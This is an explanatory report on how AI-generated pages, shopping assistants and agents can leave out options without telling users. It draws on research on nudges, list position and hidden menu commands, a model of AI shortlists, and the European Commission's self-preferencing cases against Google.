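# Detecting when AI-adapted interfaces narrow user choices without disclosure

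## What is an AI-adapted interface, and where can options drop out?

An AI-adapted interface is a page, list, menu or conversation whose contents an AI system selects or builds for a particular user or request. For example, a shop's website might respond to a search for "kettle" with a page of buying advice that features four products, or a chatbot might answer a question about which hotel to book. The company that runs the interface, called the operator, can set what the AI system shows.

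On a conventional shopping site, developers design the page in advance, and a shopper who doubts the first results can usually go to page two or loosen a filter. When an AI system composes the page for a single request, there may be no page two, and nobody else may see the same page, so an option can be left out without any sign that it existed.

Software hid options from users before today's AI. Microsoft Office 2000 hid menu commands that the user rarely chose, but a small double arrow at the bottom of the menu showed that commands were missing and opened the full menu. Adaptive interfaces of that era often switched among a limited number of states that designers had defined in advance. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2009 article by Leah Findlater and Krzysztof Gajos for the finding that such adaptation sometimes made software less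 predictable and gave users less control. Unlike the Office menu, a page that a model writes on the spot has no full version for the user to open.

### Pages, assistants and agents

Researchers and companies call the most far-reaching form of AI-adapted interface "generative UI" (for user interface). In *What does Generative UI mean for HCI Practice?*, Lindley, Williams and colleagues define it as "interfaces created by AI models". A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, answers a question with a working page or widget, with cards, sliders or a calculator, instead of a block of text.

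Google and OpenAI both offer AI-adapted interfaces to the general public. Search Engine Journal dates their arrival in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, to November 2025. In *5 new ways to level up your learning with Search*, Verma (2026) announced in August 2026 that they had launched worldwide in English in AI Mode and had begun to reach AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with many ordinary search results. Google's *Use visual layout or dynamic view in Gemini Apps* describes an experiment in which the Gemini assistant designs and codes an interface for one prompt. ChatGPT gained a feature called Intelligent UI on 7 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), it can now mix text with side-by-side comparisons and interactive tools, and can choose the format automatically.

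Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?* describes a spectrum of how much freedom the model has over such a page. At the controlled end, the model picks from a fixed library of components that developers built by hand. In the middle, it returns a structured description of cards and lists, which the app draws. At the open end, it writes the page's code. *Solaris* (Alaluf, Geyer and colleagues, 2026) goes further and generates the interface directly as images, frame by frame, in response to what the user does.

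Chen and colleagues published a detailed description of a system that writes the code for a page in response to a user's query. Their model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7, first turns the query into a specification of the user's goal and the features the page needs. From this it makes a formal plan of the page's views and how each element responds to a click. It then writes the code using ready-made components, along with examples and data from a web search. A language model also writes a scoring rubric for each query and grades several candidate pages out of 100. The system reworks the best candidate until one scores 90 or five rounds have passed.

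Annotators preferred these interfaces to plain chat answers from the same model in 84% of comparisons, and preferred the chat answers in 12%. When 76 participants brought queries from their own use, the gap narrowed to 50.8% for the interfaces and 41.1% for chat. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) similarly reported that raters chose pages from Google's system over a formatted chat answer 82.8% of the time. Neither study counted the options that a page left out. Chen and colleagues asked annotators about seven qualities, including usability, clarity and visual appeal. High ratings on such qualities are not evidence that a page is complete, because raters comparing two finished pages cannot penalize one for omitting a product they have never heard of.

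A shopping assistant is a more familiar kind of AI-adapted interface. It answers a request with a handful of product cards. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* explains that ChatGPT can show products with pictures, details and ways to purchase when a question suggests that the user wants to buy something. In May 2026, Amazon introduced Alexa for Shopping to its customers in the United States. It answers questions typed into the store's main search bar, compares products, builds personal shopping guides and places AI-written overviews above the search results. Amazon says the assistant's predecessor, Rufus, helped more than 300 million customers in 2025. Alexa for Shopping appears where shoppers expect the ordinary results, on the site of a company that also sells its own brands.

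An agent goes further and makes the purchase. OpenAI launched always-on agents, which it calls dots, in September 2026, and The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026) reports their arrival in the United Kingdom alongside Muse, Meta's assistant. In November OpenAI added a wallet that dots can use to make payments, initially available to some subscribers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card before any payment. This review doesn't include the options the agent considered and passed over, so the user may see only one option when paying.

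### What counts as a missing option

Suppose a user asks a retailer's website for a kettle. The ordinary results page shows 20 kettles. The AI-generated page shows 4 of those 20, and 2 of the 4 are the retailer's own brand.

The eligible set contains every available option that meets the user's request, here every suitable kettle in stock, including those the ordinary site would list only on its later pages. The reference set contains the options the user would have seen without the adaptation, here the 20 kettles. The displayed set contains the options the interface shows, here the 4. Narrowing occurs when the displayed set omits options that are in the reference set. The narrowing is undisclosed if nobody tells the user that the page omits options, by what criterion, or in whose interest.

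The eligible set is a poor baseline because hardly any page shows everything in stock, and outsiders seldom know what the stock is. Comparison with the reference set isolates what the adaptation changed. However, the reference set comes from the ordinary page, which the operator also designs and which may already favour the operator's products. A chatbot often has no ordinary page, so a tester has to construct one and defend the choice.

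Narrowing differs from two milder treatments, demotion and framing, in which the option still appears. If the generated page lists all 20 kettles but puts a cheap rival at the very bottom, it has demoted the rival. If it shows the rival near the top but labels it "basic", next to an own-brand kettle labelled "best for families", it has framed the rival unfavourably. ChatGPT writes labels of this sort itself. OpenAI cautions that "Budget-friendly" may mean only that reviewers often mention good value, and that the product need not be the cheapest.

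Demotion and framing can both sway a choice, but the user can still scroll down to a low-ranked kettle or distrust its label. Neither is possible when the kettle is missing from the page. A kettle behind a "show more" button could be counted as either present or missing, so anyone who measures narrowing has to state in advance how to count such cases.

### From catalogue to screen

An option passes through several stages before reaching the user and can drop out at any of them. Operators arrange these stages differently and only partly document them.

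The candidate pool is the set of options that the system could show. On a retailer's own site, this is roughly the catalogue. A general assistant has to assemble its pool from many merchants, so whether a merchant is included depends partly on administrative steps. ChatGPT already receives product data for shops on Shopify, a platform for online stores, while other merchants can apply to send OpenAI a direct feed. When OpenAI launched shopping research, a slower and more thorough mode, in November 2025, it directed merchants who wanted to be sure they were eligible to an allowlisting process. A small kettle maker that has done none of this may be missing from the pool before anyone asks for a kettle, and only a shopper who already knew of the maker could notice.

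Retrieval reduces the pool to the items that seem to match the request. A kettle can drop out here because the seller listed it as a "1.7 L cordless jug" and never used the word "kettle". It can also drop out because its listed price is out of date. OpenAI warns that merchants' price changes can take time to reach ChatGPT, so a kettle that now costs $28 may still look too expensive for a user with a $30 budget. OpenAI also says that product selection takes into account responses the model generates before it considers any new search results. This presumably helps products that were already well known when OpenAI trained the model.

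Researchers can see part of this stage. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put product questions to several AI systems in September 2026, including OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which they accessed through the company's interface for software developers. For each question, the model's search returned about 37 web pages, and its answer cited about 3. These figures count sources, not products, and a page may inform an answer without being cited. Still, they give an idea of how few of the retrieved pages an ordinary reader could trace from the answer.

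Filters then remove some of the matching items. OpenAI applies safety standards and product policies, and its shopping research mode avoids sites that it regards as low-quality or spammy. Other filters use what the system has stored about the user. In OpenAI's example, someone who has said that they dislike clowns searches for goofy dog costumes, and ChatGPT "may leave out clown costumes". OpenAI acknowledges that the user might have liked one. The user can correct a wrong guess if they suspect one, but results filtered without notice look complete, whereas an outright refusal to help with a purchase is obvious.

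ChatGPT then ranks the remaining products. OpenAI says price, reviews and ease of use may affect which products it chooses, and price counts for more when the user has named a budget. ChatGPT also ranks the merchants that sell each product. The price in its first response typically comes from the top-ranked merchant and may not be the lowest, so the user may not see a cheaper offer for the same product until they open its details.

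Operators can also favour their own interests when ranking options, and this is hard to detect because a little extra weight for own-brand goods looks the same on screen as a judgement of quality. Public assurances about this can change. On 31 October 2026, OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* stated that product results were not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". The 16 November version drops that assurance but still states that product results are not ads. The deletion does not show that partnerships now influence the results.

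Ranking alone only moves options down the list, but a layout has a fixed number of places, so options ranked too low are left out. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, tells designers to limit carousels (swipeable rows of cards) to between 3 and 8 items, and names product listings as a typical use. OpenAI recommends its own carousels for "a small list of similar items". An eight-card limit would leave out the ninth-ranked kettle, which would have appeared in the upper half of the ordinary results page.

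Technical rules can further limit how many options an interface shows. *Google's A2UI turns AI agent replies into forms, maps and cards* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an agent using A2UI, Google's toolkit for generated interfaces, may draw only components that the app has registered in advance. This is a sensible way to stop attackers from slipping malicious code onto the page, but it also means that the agent cannot show a long list if the developer has registered a small carousel and no long list. Where the model writes the whole page, as in the system that Leviathan and colleagues built, the number of options depends on the model and on the operator's standing instructions to it. Users can count the cards on the page, but they cannot tell from the count how many other kettles the system considered.

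Many assistants end their answers with a question. OpenAI advertised at launch that its shopping research feature "asks smart clarifying questions" (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Shopping Research Assistant In ChatGPT*, 2025). Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found such questions in 82% of the ChatGPT answers that recommended a product, 94% of Gemini's and 97% of AI Overviews'. A follow-up question can bring lost options back, for instance when the user's reply corrects a wrong guess about what they need. It can also remove options, as when "Glass or stainless steel?" rules out plastic kettles whichever of the two the user picks. This stage is the easiest to notice because the user reads the question and can answer "neither", but they don't see which products each answer eliminates.

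### Why omission alone proves nothing

Every interface leaves things out. A page listing 20 kettles omits the rest of the stock, and a shop assistant who fetches three from the back room omits more. Screens are small and people have limited patience, which is a large part of why they ask for help. Operators present the shorter list as the service. OpenAI promotes product search in ChatGPT as an alternative to "scrolling through pages of results", and Google Research's *Generative UI* envisions users getting an interface made for their needs instead of having to choose from a catalogue of applications. OpenAI also discloses on its help page that ChatGPT may not show all available products.

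A short list does not always end the search. *Straight to the Product* (Ai, 2026) linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their later visits to twenty large online retailers, and found that shoppers went to the product the assistant had named and then kept browsing.

The two own-brand kettles may be among the four for several reasons. They may be cheap and well reviewed, so a neutral expert might have picked them too. The retailer may hold more complete data on its own goods than on other makers', so that retrieval finds them more reliably even if no one intended it. Or the retailer may have given its own brand extra weight in the ranking, which would be self-preferencing, meaning that a platform treats its own products better than rivals' products on the same platform. The finished page looks identical in all three cases, so to tell them apart an investigator needs either access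 to the system's inner workings or a set of comparison pages that differ from the first in one known respect.

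## How much does leaving out an option change what people choose?

Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented, which affects what people choose. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They defined a nudge as any part of that arrangement that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing anyone's financial incentives, and said it must be easy and cheap to avoid. A shop that puts its own kettle at eye level and a rival's on the bottom shelf is nudging its customers, because they can still bend down and pick up the rival's.

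Leaving the rival's kettle off the page fails this test for many users. The omission is not a ban, since the retailer still sells the kettle. It is a small inconvenience to a shopper who knows the kettle's name and can search for it. But a shopper who has never heard of the kettle won't know to look for it, so the omission is a complete barrier however easy searching is.

Firm preferences also protect people less against omission than against nudges. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on emotion and self-regulation, reports that how easily a nudge sways people depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours. Someone who wants a plain, cheap kettle can ignore a badge that recommends an expensive one, but can't choose the plain one if the page leaves it out.

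The direct effect of omitting an option is the number of people who would have chosen it, minus those who find it anyway. Suppose that 30 of every 100 shoppers would have bought a certain kettle from the ordinary results page. If an AI-generated page omits it and 5 of the 30 still find it, 25 choices change. The effect can be large for a popular option and is zero for one that nobody would have chosen. How much the 25 shoppers lose depends on how close the best remaining kettle comes to the one they would have bought.

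### Defaults and the dispute over nudges

Researchers have studied nudges far more than silent omission, so this section uses nudge experiments as a benchmark. The best-known nudge is the default, the option that takes effect unless someone picks another. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) describes a study in which 82% of participants chose to donate when donating was the default, 42% when it was not, and 79% when there was no default. It also cites a company where 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when the employer had preselected it, compared with 50% when employees had to opt in. Even with these strong defaults, 18% of the participants declined to donate and 14% of the employees stayed out of the plan.

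In a 2019 meta-analysis, Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled the results of 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants. They reported an average effect of 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations in a plain-language account, Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*. When people had two options, they chose the preselected one 27% more on average. The effect varied considerably between studies, and White and colleagues note that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

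Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled experiments on all kinds of nudges. Their meta-analysis covered more than 200 studies and 440 effect sizes, according to a later review, *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to medium, and concluded that nudging works in many different settings.

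Critics replied within months that the published studies were a skewed sample. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, so experiments in which a nudge did nothing tend to stay unpublished, and the average of the published ones is too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several statistical models of this bias. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, with a 95% credible interval from 0.00 to 0.14. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average effect was 0.11.

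For the full set of studies, the corrected results were inconclusive about whether nudges have an average effect. There was evidence against an average effect for nudges that supply information, such as labels, and for those that help people with a decision, such as reminders. For nudges that change the structure of a decision, the evidence was inconclusive, with a corrected estimate of 0.12 and an interval from 0.00 to 0.43. This category is the most relevant here because it includes defaults and changes to the range of options. Maier and colleagues also found that effects differed between studies in nearly every category, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does not.

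In a separate reply, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) argued that there is no reason to expect nudges to have large and consistent effects. Results from outside universities fit that view. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions*, a study of signs encouraging people to take the stairs, cites a comparison of nudges in academic journals with trials by "nudge units", teams that apply nudges for governments and other clients. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 in the units' trials.

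This dispute is about how much presentation sways people who are still shown every option. It gives reason to doubt that a "best for families" label on an own-brand kettle sways many buyers. The effect of leaving an option out does not depend on any psychological weakness, so the dispute gives no comparable reason to doubt it.

### Position in a list

Demoting an option, or moving it lower in a list, falls between labeling it and leaving it out. The effect is hard to measure on an ordinary site because the better options tend to be near the top, so a first result may be popular because of its position or its quality. The travel site Expedia avoided this problem in a field experiment by showing some users hotels in random order.

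In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2018) used data from randomized hotel rankings. A hotel's position affected whether users looked at it in detail, but had no effect on which hotel they bought among those they had looked at. Using a model of how people search, Ursu estimated that, on average, each place further down the list discouraged users from looking at a hotel roughly as much as a $1.92 cost would have. Earlier estimates, made without randomized rankings, were higher.

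Ranking in this experiment affected choices by directing attention. Most potential buyers never looked at a hotel far down the list, but those who did were as likely to book it as if it had ranked higher. For a user who never scrolls, a hotel at the bottom is effectively missing, which is why click data became important evidence in the European Commission's case against Google.

### The case for shorter lists

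People faced with many options may put off the decision, choose badly or feel less satisfied with their choice. Psychologists call this choice overload, and it is the main argument that a shorter list can help users. Long and colleagues found in a field experiment that larger sets of recommendations can reduce purchases, partly by discouraging shoppers from starting to search (cited in Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026, *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*).

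Two meta-analyses disagree on how general choice overload is. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) pooled 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found that extra options had an average effect of virtually zero. Extra options hurt in some experiments and helped in others. The researchers identified several conditions that might matter, but none that reliably produced overload.

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants and found that choice overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare, when the decision is difficult (under time pressure, for example), when people are unsure what they want, and when they mainly want to save effort. After accounting for these conditions, they found that larger assortments produced overload overall.

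The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because we would expect an average near zero if long lists hurt some people and help others. On Chernev and colleagues' account, a short list is likely to help a first-time buyer who cannot tell one laptop processor from another, but it does little for someone replacing a kettle with the same model. Many people who turn to an AI assistant probably resemble the laptop buyer, which supports the operators' case for short lists. However, overload doesn't justify keeping any particular options, since a list of four independent kettles would reduce overload as much as a list of four own-brand kettles.

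### What users stop noticing

In *Evaluating Reduced-Functionality Interfaces According to Feature Findability and Awareness*, Findlater and McGrenere (2007) tested how hiding options in software menus affects people's knowledge of them. They randomly assigned 30 people with little or no experience of Microsoft PowerPoint to three versions of the program, 10 to each. The full version had 260 commands, and the minimal version had only the 44 most common ones. In the marked version, the same 44 commands worked, and most of the others were visible but blocked, with a faded icon and a small "x".

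Participants first edited a short presentation in their assigned version, then did a longer task in the full version. On the first task, the minimal group found the commands they needed faster than the full group. No one in the minimal group exceeded the two-minute limit on a step, while members of the full group exceeded it 1.6 times on average.

The drawback appeared in a recognition test at the end. Participants saw a list of 20 advanced commands that neither task had required, mixed with five invented ones, and marked those they definitely remembered. After a correction for guessing, the full group recognized 7.1 of the 20 on average and the minimal group 3.1. The minimal group scored lower even though it had used the full version, with the missing commands restored, for the whole second task, which took about 26 minutes on average. Part of the reason may be that the full group had spent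 longer with those commands.

The marked group recognized 6.2 commands. This suggests that showing people what they cannot use preserves most of their awareness of it, though the difference from the minimal group was not statistically significant. Participants did not like the marks, and nine of the ten in the marked group would rather have continued with the full version. Users were happiest to keep the minimal version, which nine of the ten in its group preferred, although it left them knowing the least about the program.

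Lower awareness did not measurably slow people down in this experiment, as the three groups took about the same time on 18 advanced commands that were new to everyone. Findlater and McGrenere suspected that the experiment was too small to detect a difference, which is plausible with 10 people in each group.

Later work is more relevant to AI because it used menus that adapt automatically. In a 2008 study with 36 participants, Findlater and McGrenere tested menus that predicted which command the user would need next. *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Findlater and Gajos, 2009) reports that menus with accurate predictions were faster to use than less accurate ones but left people less aware of the commands they had not used. In a follow-up study, people who had worked with the accurate menus did worse on new tasks.

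Better personalization may therefore make missing options harder to notice, because a user who keeps getting what they need has little reason to explore. Findlater and Gajos did not consider this a fault in every case, suggesting that awareness matters more in software people are expected to master and that speed may matter more in programs they use only occasionally. Their analysis excluded systems that recommend content, so applying it to kettles rather than menu commands is an extrapolation. The extrapolation seems most reasonable for services people use every week, such as a grocery site or a general assistant, where each short list can shape what they think is available.

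### How an accurate shortlist can leave a buyer worse off

Removing one option can change the appeal of the others, although the arithmetic at the start of this section assumed it does not. Guo and colleagues recall that the American kitchenware retailer Williams-Sonoma once added a larger, more expensive bread maker to its range. Sales of its existing model rose, although that model's price and quality had not changed. By the same logic, an assistant that left out the expensive bread maker might have reduced sales of the cheaper one.

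Guo and colleagues built a mathematical model of this effect in AI shopping. The model has three products, A, B and C, ranked from highest to lowest quality. A retail platform hosts two of them, and the third is sold elsewhere. A buyer's true benefit from a product is θq − p, where q is its quality, p is its price and θ is how much the buyer will pay for each unit of quality.

Buyers who compare two products misjudge the balance between price and quality. They give full weight to whichever differs more in proportion and multiply the other by δ, a number between one-half and one. If one kettle is double the price of another but its quality is only 50% higher, price stands out, and the buyer acts as if the benefit were δθq − p, where q is quality, p is price and θ is the value of each unit of quality to the buyer. A lower δ means a stronger distortion.

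Without AI, buyers compare the two products that the platform hosts. With AI, the platform can offer one of two services, assistance or delegation. Both cover all three products and have exact information about what each buyer is willing to pay for quality. Assistance recommends the two products with the highest true benefit for the buyer, who then compares them. Delegation picks the single best product, and the buyer only approves or declines the purchase.

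The following numbers are invented to show how assistance can go wrong. The platform hosts A and C, δ is 0.7, and one shopper values the three kettles at $100, $70 and $50. Sellers lower their prices slightly once the assistant is available.

| Kettle | Worth to the shopper | Price without AI | Price with the assistant | True benefit with the assistant | Benefit as the shopper perceives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
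| A | $100 | $60 | $58 | $42 | $12 |
| B | $70 | Not offered | $36 | $34 | $13 |
| C | $50 | $27 | $25 | $25 | Not on the shortlist |

Without AI, the shopper compares A with C. Price stands out, so A seems to offer a benefit of $10 (70% of its $100 value, minus its $60 price) and C seems to offer $8. The shopper buys A and gains a true benefit of $40. The assistant then correctly ranks A first and B second, and leaves out C. Price still stands out, but now B seems slightly better than A. The shopper buys B and gains $34, which is $6 less than before, even though A is still on the list and now costs less.

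Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox. The assistant ranks the products in the buyer's true interest, yet the buyer still ends up with a worse purchase. The cause is the change in which product appears next to A, not the length of the list, since the buyer compares two products in both cases. A's extra quality looked worth its price beside C, but not beside B.

Buyers as a group can gain despite such losses. When the platform hosts A and C, assistance lowers both prices and raises the total benefit to consumers in every equilibrium that Guo and colleagues found (an equilibrium is a set of prices that no seller would want to change alone). When the platform hosts A and B, assistance can instead raise both prices. B appears on the shortlists of both thrifty buyers and those who care more about quality, but its seller can set only one price. The seller may keep that price high and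 let the thrifty buyers go to C. A then faces weaker competition from B, so its price rises too.

Delegating the choice to an AI agent removes the faulty comparison. In the example, the agent would pick A, and the shopper would gain $42. If prices stayed fixed, no buyer could end up worse off than without AI, but sellers adjust their prices here too. Buyers who focus on price force sellers to compete harder. An agent gives quality its full weight, so the seller of a better product can sometimes charge more. If the platform hosts A and B and both prices rise, consumers as a group lose.

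The platform earns commission only on the products it hosts, so it has its own reasons to prefer one service to the other. Where the model allows a comparison, no AI design is more profitable than delegation with A and B as the hosted products. This design can leave consumers better or worse off than the platform's best arrangement without AI, depending on the qualities of the products and the strength of the distortion.

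Guo and colleagues derived these results from theory, without observing shoppers or using sales data, and the results hold for three products and a shortlist of exactly two. They also assumed an unusually good assistant, which has perfect information about each buyer's preferences and ignores the platform's commission when it ranks products. They point out that an assistant could avoid the paradox by predicting how the buyer will compare the products and choosing the pair to suit. The assistant in the example would pass an audit that checked only whether the best product was on the shortlist, so auditors would also need to record what people buy from the list.

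## How did the European Commission show that Google favours its own services?

The European Commission has twice found that Google favoured its own services in its search results. In 2017, under competition law, it used data on clicks and traffic to show that Google's conduct could harm rivals. In July 2026, under the newer Digital Markets Act, it only had to show that Google treated its own services better on the page. Both decisions concern ordinary search results, but Google now puts AI-written answers above or in place of those results.

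### The Google Shopping case

The first case was about comparison shopping services, which are websites that gather offers from many online shops so that people can compare prices and click through to a retailer. Google ran one, later called Google Shopping, that competed with independent sites. Those sites relied on Google's search results for many of their visitors.

The Commission began its case in 2010 and fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 (Kirkwood, 2026, *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine*). It found that Google had abused a dominant position in 13 national markets for general search, including the United Kingdom's, according to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment (Preliminary Issue)* (2025) in a later British damages claim.

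Google's general ranking algorithms included criteria that pushed comparison sites down the results. Its own comparison service was exempt from those algorithms and appeared at or near the top of the page, in a box with pictures and prices. The Commission reported in its 2017 announcement of the decision that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results.

This was demotion rather than narrowing, because shoppers could still click through to page four. The Commission therefore had to show that hardly anyone did. It reported that on desktop computers, the ten ordinary results on the first page received about 95% of all clicks on ordinary results, with about 35% going to the top result alone. The first result on page two received about 1%, which left about 4% for all the other results from page two onwards, including any rival on page four.

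These figures do not prove that position drives clicks, since the top result may be the most relevant. The Commission therefore cited evidence that moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half. Only the position changed, so relevance can't explain the drop. Expedia's randomized hotel rankings similarly separated the effect of position from that of quality.

The Commission also reported that traffic to Google's comparison service grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom and 35-fold in Germany after the conduct began in each country. Traffic to certain rival sites fell suddenly after the demotions, by 85% in the United Kingdom and up to 92% in Germany. The growth figures are weak evidence on their own, because a service that starts with few visitors can grow 45-fold without taking many from anyone else. The sudden drops are stronger evidence because they followed the demotions,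 although they cover only some rivals.

Google challenged the decision in the EU's General Court, arguing in part that the Commission should have worked out a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to rivals' traffic without the conduct. The court rejected this requirement in *Case T‑612/17* (2021). The abuse consisted of the demotions and the prominent box together, so a useful counterfactual would have had to remove both. Removing only Google's box, for example, would not show how rivals would have fared on equal terms.

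The judges upheld the fine and most of the decision. They accepted that the Commission had shown at least potential effects on competition among comparison shopping services. They overturned the finding that Google's conduct had also harmed competition between general search engines, because the Commission had not shown even potential effects there.

In September 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's final appeal. It held that Google's conduct was abusive because of the circumstances, including how much traffic its search engine supplied, how strongly users concentrated on the first few results, and how hard it was for rivals to replace lost visitors. It did not hold that a dominant company breaks the law whenever it favours its own products. The click evidence therefore helped to show that the conduct was unlawful, as well as how large its effect was.

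### A rule that applies in advance

The Google Shopping case took about 14 years. The Digital Markets Act instead sets rules in advance for very large platforms that the Commission designates as gatekeepers. Article 6(5) bans gatekeepers from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from third parties. It also requires ranking conditions to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory.

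The rule began to apply to Google Search on 7 March 2024, and the Commission opened an investigation later that month. On 23 July 2026 it found that Google had broken the rule and fined the company €460 million. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) also covers a €430 million fine over Google's app store.

MLex's *EU publishes text of Google sanction under self-preferencing rules* (2026) reports that the Commission released the full text in early September. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, describes the 153-page decision in detail. The decision covers nine Google services. Six help people find or buy things: Google Maps and the services for products, flights, trains, lodging and local places. The other three provide translations, sports information and games.

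For each service, the Commission tested whether three conditions were met: Google offers a service that is distinct from its search engine and appears in or alongside the search results, third parties offer similar services that Google also ranks there, and Google treats its own service more favourably.

### What counts as a separate service

The Commission started from the legal definition of a search engine, a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns information related to their request. A box on the results page can fall outside this definition because of what it does or where its contents come from.

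Google's hotel box is an example of the first kind. It contains a map that users can drag and filter, a calendar, a selector for up to six guests and a list of up to four places to stay. The Commission regarded this as more than searching the web because people can compare competing offers and move towards a booking. The same reasoning applies to the box that appears when someone searches for "play solitaire", because playing a card game is not searching. Google also writes the code for these games instead of finding them on other websites.

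Google builds its sports information panel mainly from data it licenses from a particular group of companies, rather than from a search across all websites. The panel would therefore count as a separate service even if users could only read it.

Only comparison shopping services can bid for places in the box of product advertisements, so a merchant who wants to advertise a kettle has to go through one of them. Google Shopping competes in the same auctions. Most of the advertisements link directly to merchants, and an insignificant fraction link to a comparison service.

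### How the Commission judged similarity and prominence

Google argued that an outside service is similar only if users treat it as an alternative. Competition authorities often use a test of this kind to define a market, asking whether customers would switch to another product if the first became worse or more expensive. The Commission rejected this approach because EU legislators had deliberately avoided it in the Digital Markets Act. The Commission compared the tasks that services perform and the functions they offer, so it did not need to establish whether readers of the French sports site L'Équipe would switch to Google's panel.

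To judge whether Google favoured its own services, the Commission compared their prominence with that of similar services from other companies. Besides position in the list, it looked at how often each service appeared, how much information it showed, whether it had pictures or other special features, and what users could do with it. Anyone looking at the results page can check much of this.

| Type of request | What Google gave its own service | What Google gave similar outside services |
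|---|---|---|
| Products | A preview page with prices, availability, ratings, shipping costs and return policies, a link to more offers, and a Products tab at the top of the page | An enhanced box in the ordinary results, but no tab for any individual service |
| Hotels and local places | Directions and address buttons that open Google Maps, and a booking button for some restaurants | No comparable links to their own interactive maps |
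| Sports | A panel of sports information | Ordinary ranked results |

Google could not end the unequal treatment by inviting rivals to supply content for its own box. If Google, without a good reason, requires outside services to become its business partners to get equal prominence, the Commission considers that they have become suppliers to Google's service and are still not being treated equally. A price-comparison site whose offers appear inside a Google box may gain some clicks, but the shopper is using Google's service, not the rival's.

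The Commission left Google to choose a remedy. Google could give similar outside services the same prominence, remove the special prominence of its own, or do something in between.

### Why the Commission did not need to prove harm

Google objected that the Commission had no evidence of harm to specialised search services, suppliers or users. The Commission replied that the Digital Markets Act applies regardless of actual or likely effects on competition. The law lists gravity, duration and recurrence as the factors for setting a fine, but not effects. It also requires the gatekeeper to demonstrate that its measures comply.

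The 2026 decision is weaker evidence than the 2017 one about what users lose, because it documents that Google's hotel box had features its rivals lacked, but not how many travellers would have booked elsewhere if the page had treated all services equally. The Commission noted that lower prominence can in itself harm companies that would otherwise have been more visible. The click data from the 2017 case make that plausible, but they cover ordinary text results and may not apply to maps, calendars and games.

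The fine was about 0.13% of the 2025 turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The law allowed a fine of up to 10%, or roughly €36 billion. The Commission counted in Google's favour that this was one of the first decisions under the new law. However, it found that Google "could not have been unaware" that it was breaking the rule, partly because the two sides had discussed the matter so often.

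### Google's replies

Google's main defence was that its boxes are search results. The law defines a search result as information in any format, and Google took this to include direct answers. It added that a service is a search engine because it searches all websites, and that this does not restrict what the service may show. No search engine displays every kind of site for every request, and crawling the web is only one way to collect data. For example, crawled prices may be out of date, while a hotel can send current ones directly.

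The Commission agreed that search results can take any format, but it did not accept that this makes every box on the page a search result. Its distinction is reasonable for a hotel box with a calendar and filters, which works much like a booking site. It is less intuitive for the sports panel, because a football score looks the same to the reader whether Google found it on the open web or licensed it, and licensed data may well be more reliable.

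Google also argued that a service is separate only if people use it for a different purpose, and that the Commission needed evidence of what users expect and do. The Commission instead judged purpose from a service's functions. This makes the rule much easier to enforce, since investigators can examine a page without surveying its users. But it also means the decision contains little evidence of how users see these boxes. Many may regard the hotel map as part of Google Search, and some who type "play solitaire" presumably just want to play the game.

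The public dispute has mostly been about whether Google's compliance with the Digital Markets Act harms users. PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal, says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said the company would have to remove instant prices and direct availability for hotels, flights and restaurants. Google has cited a survey of 5,000 European consumers by the research firm Nextrade, in which 60% said they had to search longer than before the Act. Among frequent travellers, 42% found hotel and flight results less helpful.

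Some hotels appear to have lost business too. The hospitality technology company Mirai found that hotels in regions covered by the law received 30% fewer clicks and 36% fewer direct bookings than hotels in other markets. These figures support Google's claim that its changes hurt some businesses that sell directly to customers.

Neither set of figures shows that the law made those losses unavoidable, because both describe the pages Google chose to build in response. The survey also relies on people's memories of how search used to work. Thomas Höppner, a competition lawyer who specialises in Digital Markets Act cases, had already argued in 2025 that the law never requires Google to remove direct links to hotels or push them down the page. He accused Google of making these changes to set hotels and airlines against comparison sites. This alleged motive is hard to test, but the decision supports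 his reading of the law, since it allows Google to keep its features if it gives similar outside services equal prominence.

### What changed after the decision

Google had until around 21 September 2026, 60 days in total, to comply, and it introduced a new results page on 8 September. *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA* (Southern, 2026) reports that the changes affect searches for hotels, flights, transport and products throughout the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

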